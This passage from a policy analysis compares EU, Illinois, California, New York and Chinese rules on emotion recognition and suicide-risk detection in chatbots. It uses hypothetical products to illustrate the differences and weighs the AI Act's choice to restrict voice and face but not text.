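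Unlike the EU's ban, the Illinois restriction makes no distinction between words, voices and faces. The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in schools but makes an exception for therapeutic devices, whereas Illinois forbids therapists to use it and does not restrict employers. The Illinois law is meant to stop machines from taking over a clinician's judgement, while the EU's is meant to stop employers and schools from gaining a new kind of power. A general chatbot that doesn't offer therapy appears to fall outside the Illinois restriction, even if many people use it as a therapist.

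California and New York require a narrower kind of detection. California's SB 243, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. Users harmed by a violation can sue, which Singer and Sheehan see as the main difference from China, where regulators prescribe and enforce the safeguards.

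New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires companion services to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and then refer the user to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces it. The law's definition of an AI companion mentions "emotional recognition algorithms", which it describes as software that interprets emotional signals in text, audio or video. This is nearly the same term as the EU's, but New York's covers written words. The law doesn't require companies to use such algorithms, and the duty to refer a user depends on what the user has expressed.

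That trigger suits the technology, because models recognise explicit suicidal statements much better than they recognise feelings. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and American rules, describes the two state laws as intervening only in extreme situations such as suicide and self-harm, and otherwise letting users decide what relationship they want with an AI. Someone who shows no explicit sign of danger may therefore get no help. Neither law requires a company to tell a relative or the police, so a mistaken flag usually leads only to an unnecessary referral.

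California also requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count may help compare services, but a company could raise it just by lowering its threshold for making referrals.

According to Duball, a range of other state legislatures had passed similar laws on disclosure and user safety by July 2026. Most of the attention is on companion chatbots, but Singer and Sheehan note that the California and New York laws are both ambiguous about whether they cover general-purpose chatbots that people use for company.

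### Four systems under these rules

This table illustrates the differences with particular products. Its first two rows describe the same hypothetical voice system, which infers sadness and anger from how people sound.

| System | Is emotion inference allowed? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Voice companion at home in the EU | Yes | Tell users about it now; meet the high-risk rules from December 2027 |
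| The same system used on staff in the EU | No, with narrow medical and safety exceptions | Strict necessity and safeguards if an exception applies |
| Text chatbot at a European university | Yes, under the AI Act | Comply with the GDPR; tell users they are talking to an AI |
| Companion app in China | Yes, and the provider must identify users in danger | Calm, assist and, in serious cases, contact a guardian or emergency contact |

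At home, a user can stop talking to an AI companion if they dislike being analysed. The company must tell them that the companion recognises emotions and must have a legal basis under the GDPR, but the AI Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027. The companion could switch to a gentler tone whenever its software classified the user's voice as sad, or even call a relative if data protection law allowed it. These rules are light, given that such a call could do real harm.

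An employer that puts the same product on workers' desks to look after their wellbeing breaks the law, even if every worker likes it. Relabelling "sadness" as "low mood" probably wouldn't help, because the guidelines warn against renaming emotions to avoid the ban. The employer could use a system that detects fatigue in drivers. It could also let staff type to a chatbot about their stress, which raises data protection questions but doesn't involve biometric data.

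Suppose the university's text chatbot reads students' messages, infers that one of them is hopeless and alerts a counsellor. Under the definition, Article 5(1)(f) doesn't apply, and neither does the duty to tell people about emotion recognition. The system wouldn't count as high-risk for emotion recognition either, though it could if the university also used it for something else on the high-risk list, such as admissions. The same chatbot would fall under the ban if the developer added typing speed to improve the classifier, or a voice mode that infers emotion from tone.

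The Chinese measures require an app to act when a user clearly states a suicide plan, and to notify a relative. They might not apply if the user tells a homework assistant instead, because educational services are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. This exemption leaves a gap, since a person in crisis is unlikely to choose an app by its legal category, but a narrower law is also easier for companies to follow.

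### Whether the biometric line follows the evidence

The best argument for treating voices and faces more strictly than text is that people have less control over them. People can delete a sentence before sending it, but they can't easily stop their voice from shaking. Evidence on validity also gives some support for stricter treatment, since El-Tawil and colleagues found that speakers' words matched their self-reports better than the sound of their voices did.

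A ban that included text would also be very hard to apply. A language model that answers "I'm sorry, that sounds awful" has, in a sense, inferred an emotion. Banning such inferences at universities could mean banning sympathetic replies, or making a chatbot ignore a student who writes that they want to die. Lawmakers could exempt ordinary conversation and safety measures, but those exemptions would cover most of what chatbots do.

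However, all of Recital 44's reasons for doubting emotion recognition also apply to writing. People express emotions differently in text depending on their culture, the situation and their own habits. Readers miss many of the emotions that writers mean to express, and language markers of depression that work for one group can fail for another. A student whom a text classifier wrongly marks as unstable is no better off than one whom a voice classifier wrongly marks as angry, because the university has the same power over both.

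The line also gives companies an incentive to switch from voice to text. A developer that can't legally analyse employees' voices can transcribe their meetings and analyse the words, perhaps with months of messages for context. That might produce somewhat better inferences, but it could be just as intrusive, and employees would lose the ban's protection.

On balance, limiting the rule to biometric data is defensible for protecting privacy but a poor way to separate valid inferences from invalid ones. The rule covers the inferences that people are least able to prevent, in the two settings where they are least able to object. But being excluded from the rule doesn't make a text system trustworthy, and companies shouldn't present the exclusion as a sign that regulators consider text-based emotion inference sound.

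The AI Act's distinction between text and voice can also hinder the detection of danger. If a student types "I'm going to kill myself tonight" to a university chatbot, the Act's ban clearly doesn't stop the system from flagging it. If the student says the same words aloud to a model that takes in audio, a cautious university lawyer might hesitate to allow the flag, because it could depend partly on the voice and the Commission treats intentions like emotions. California's rule handles this better because it depends on whether the user has expressed suicidal thoughts, whether in text or speech.
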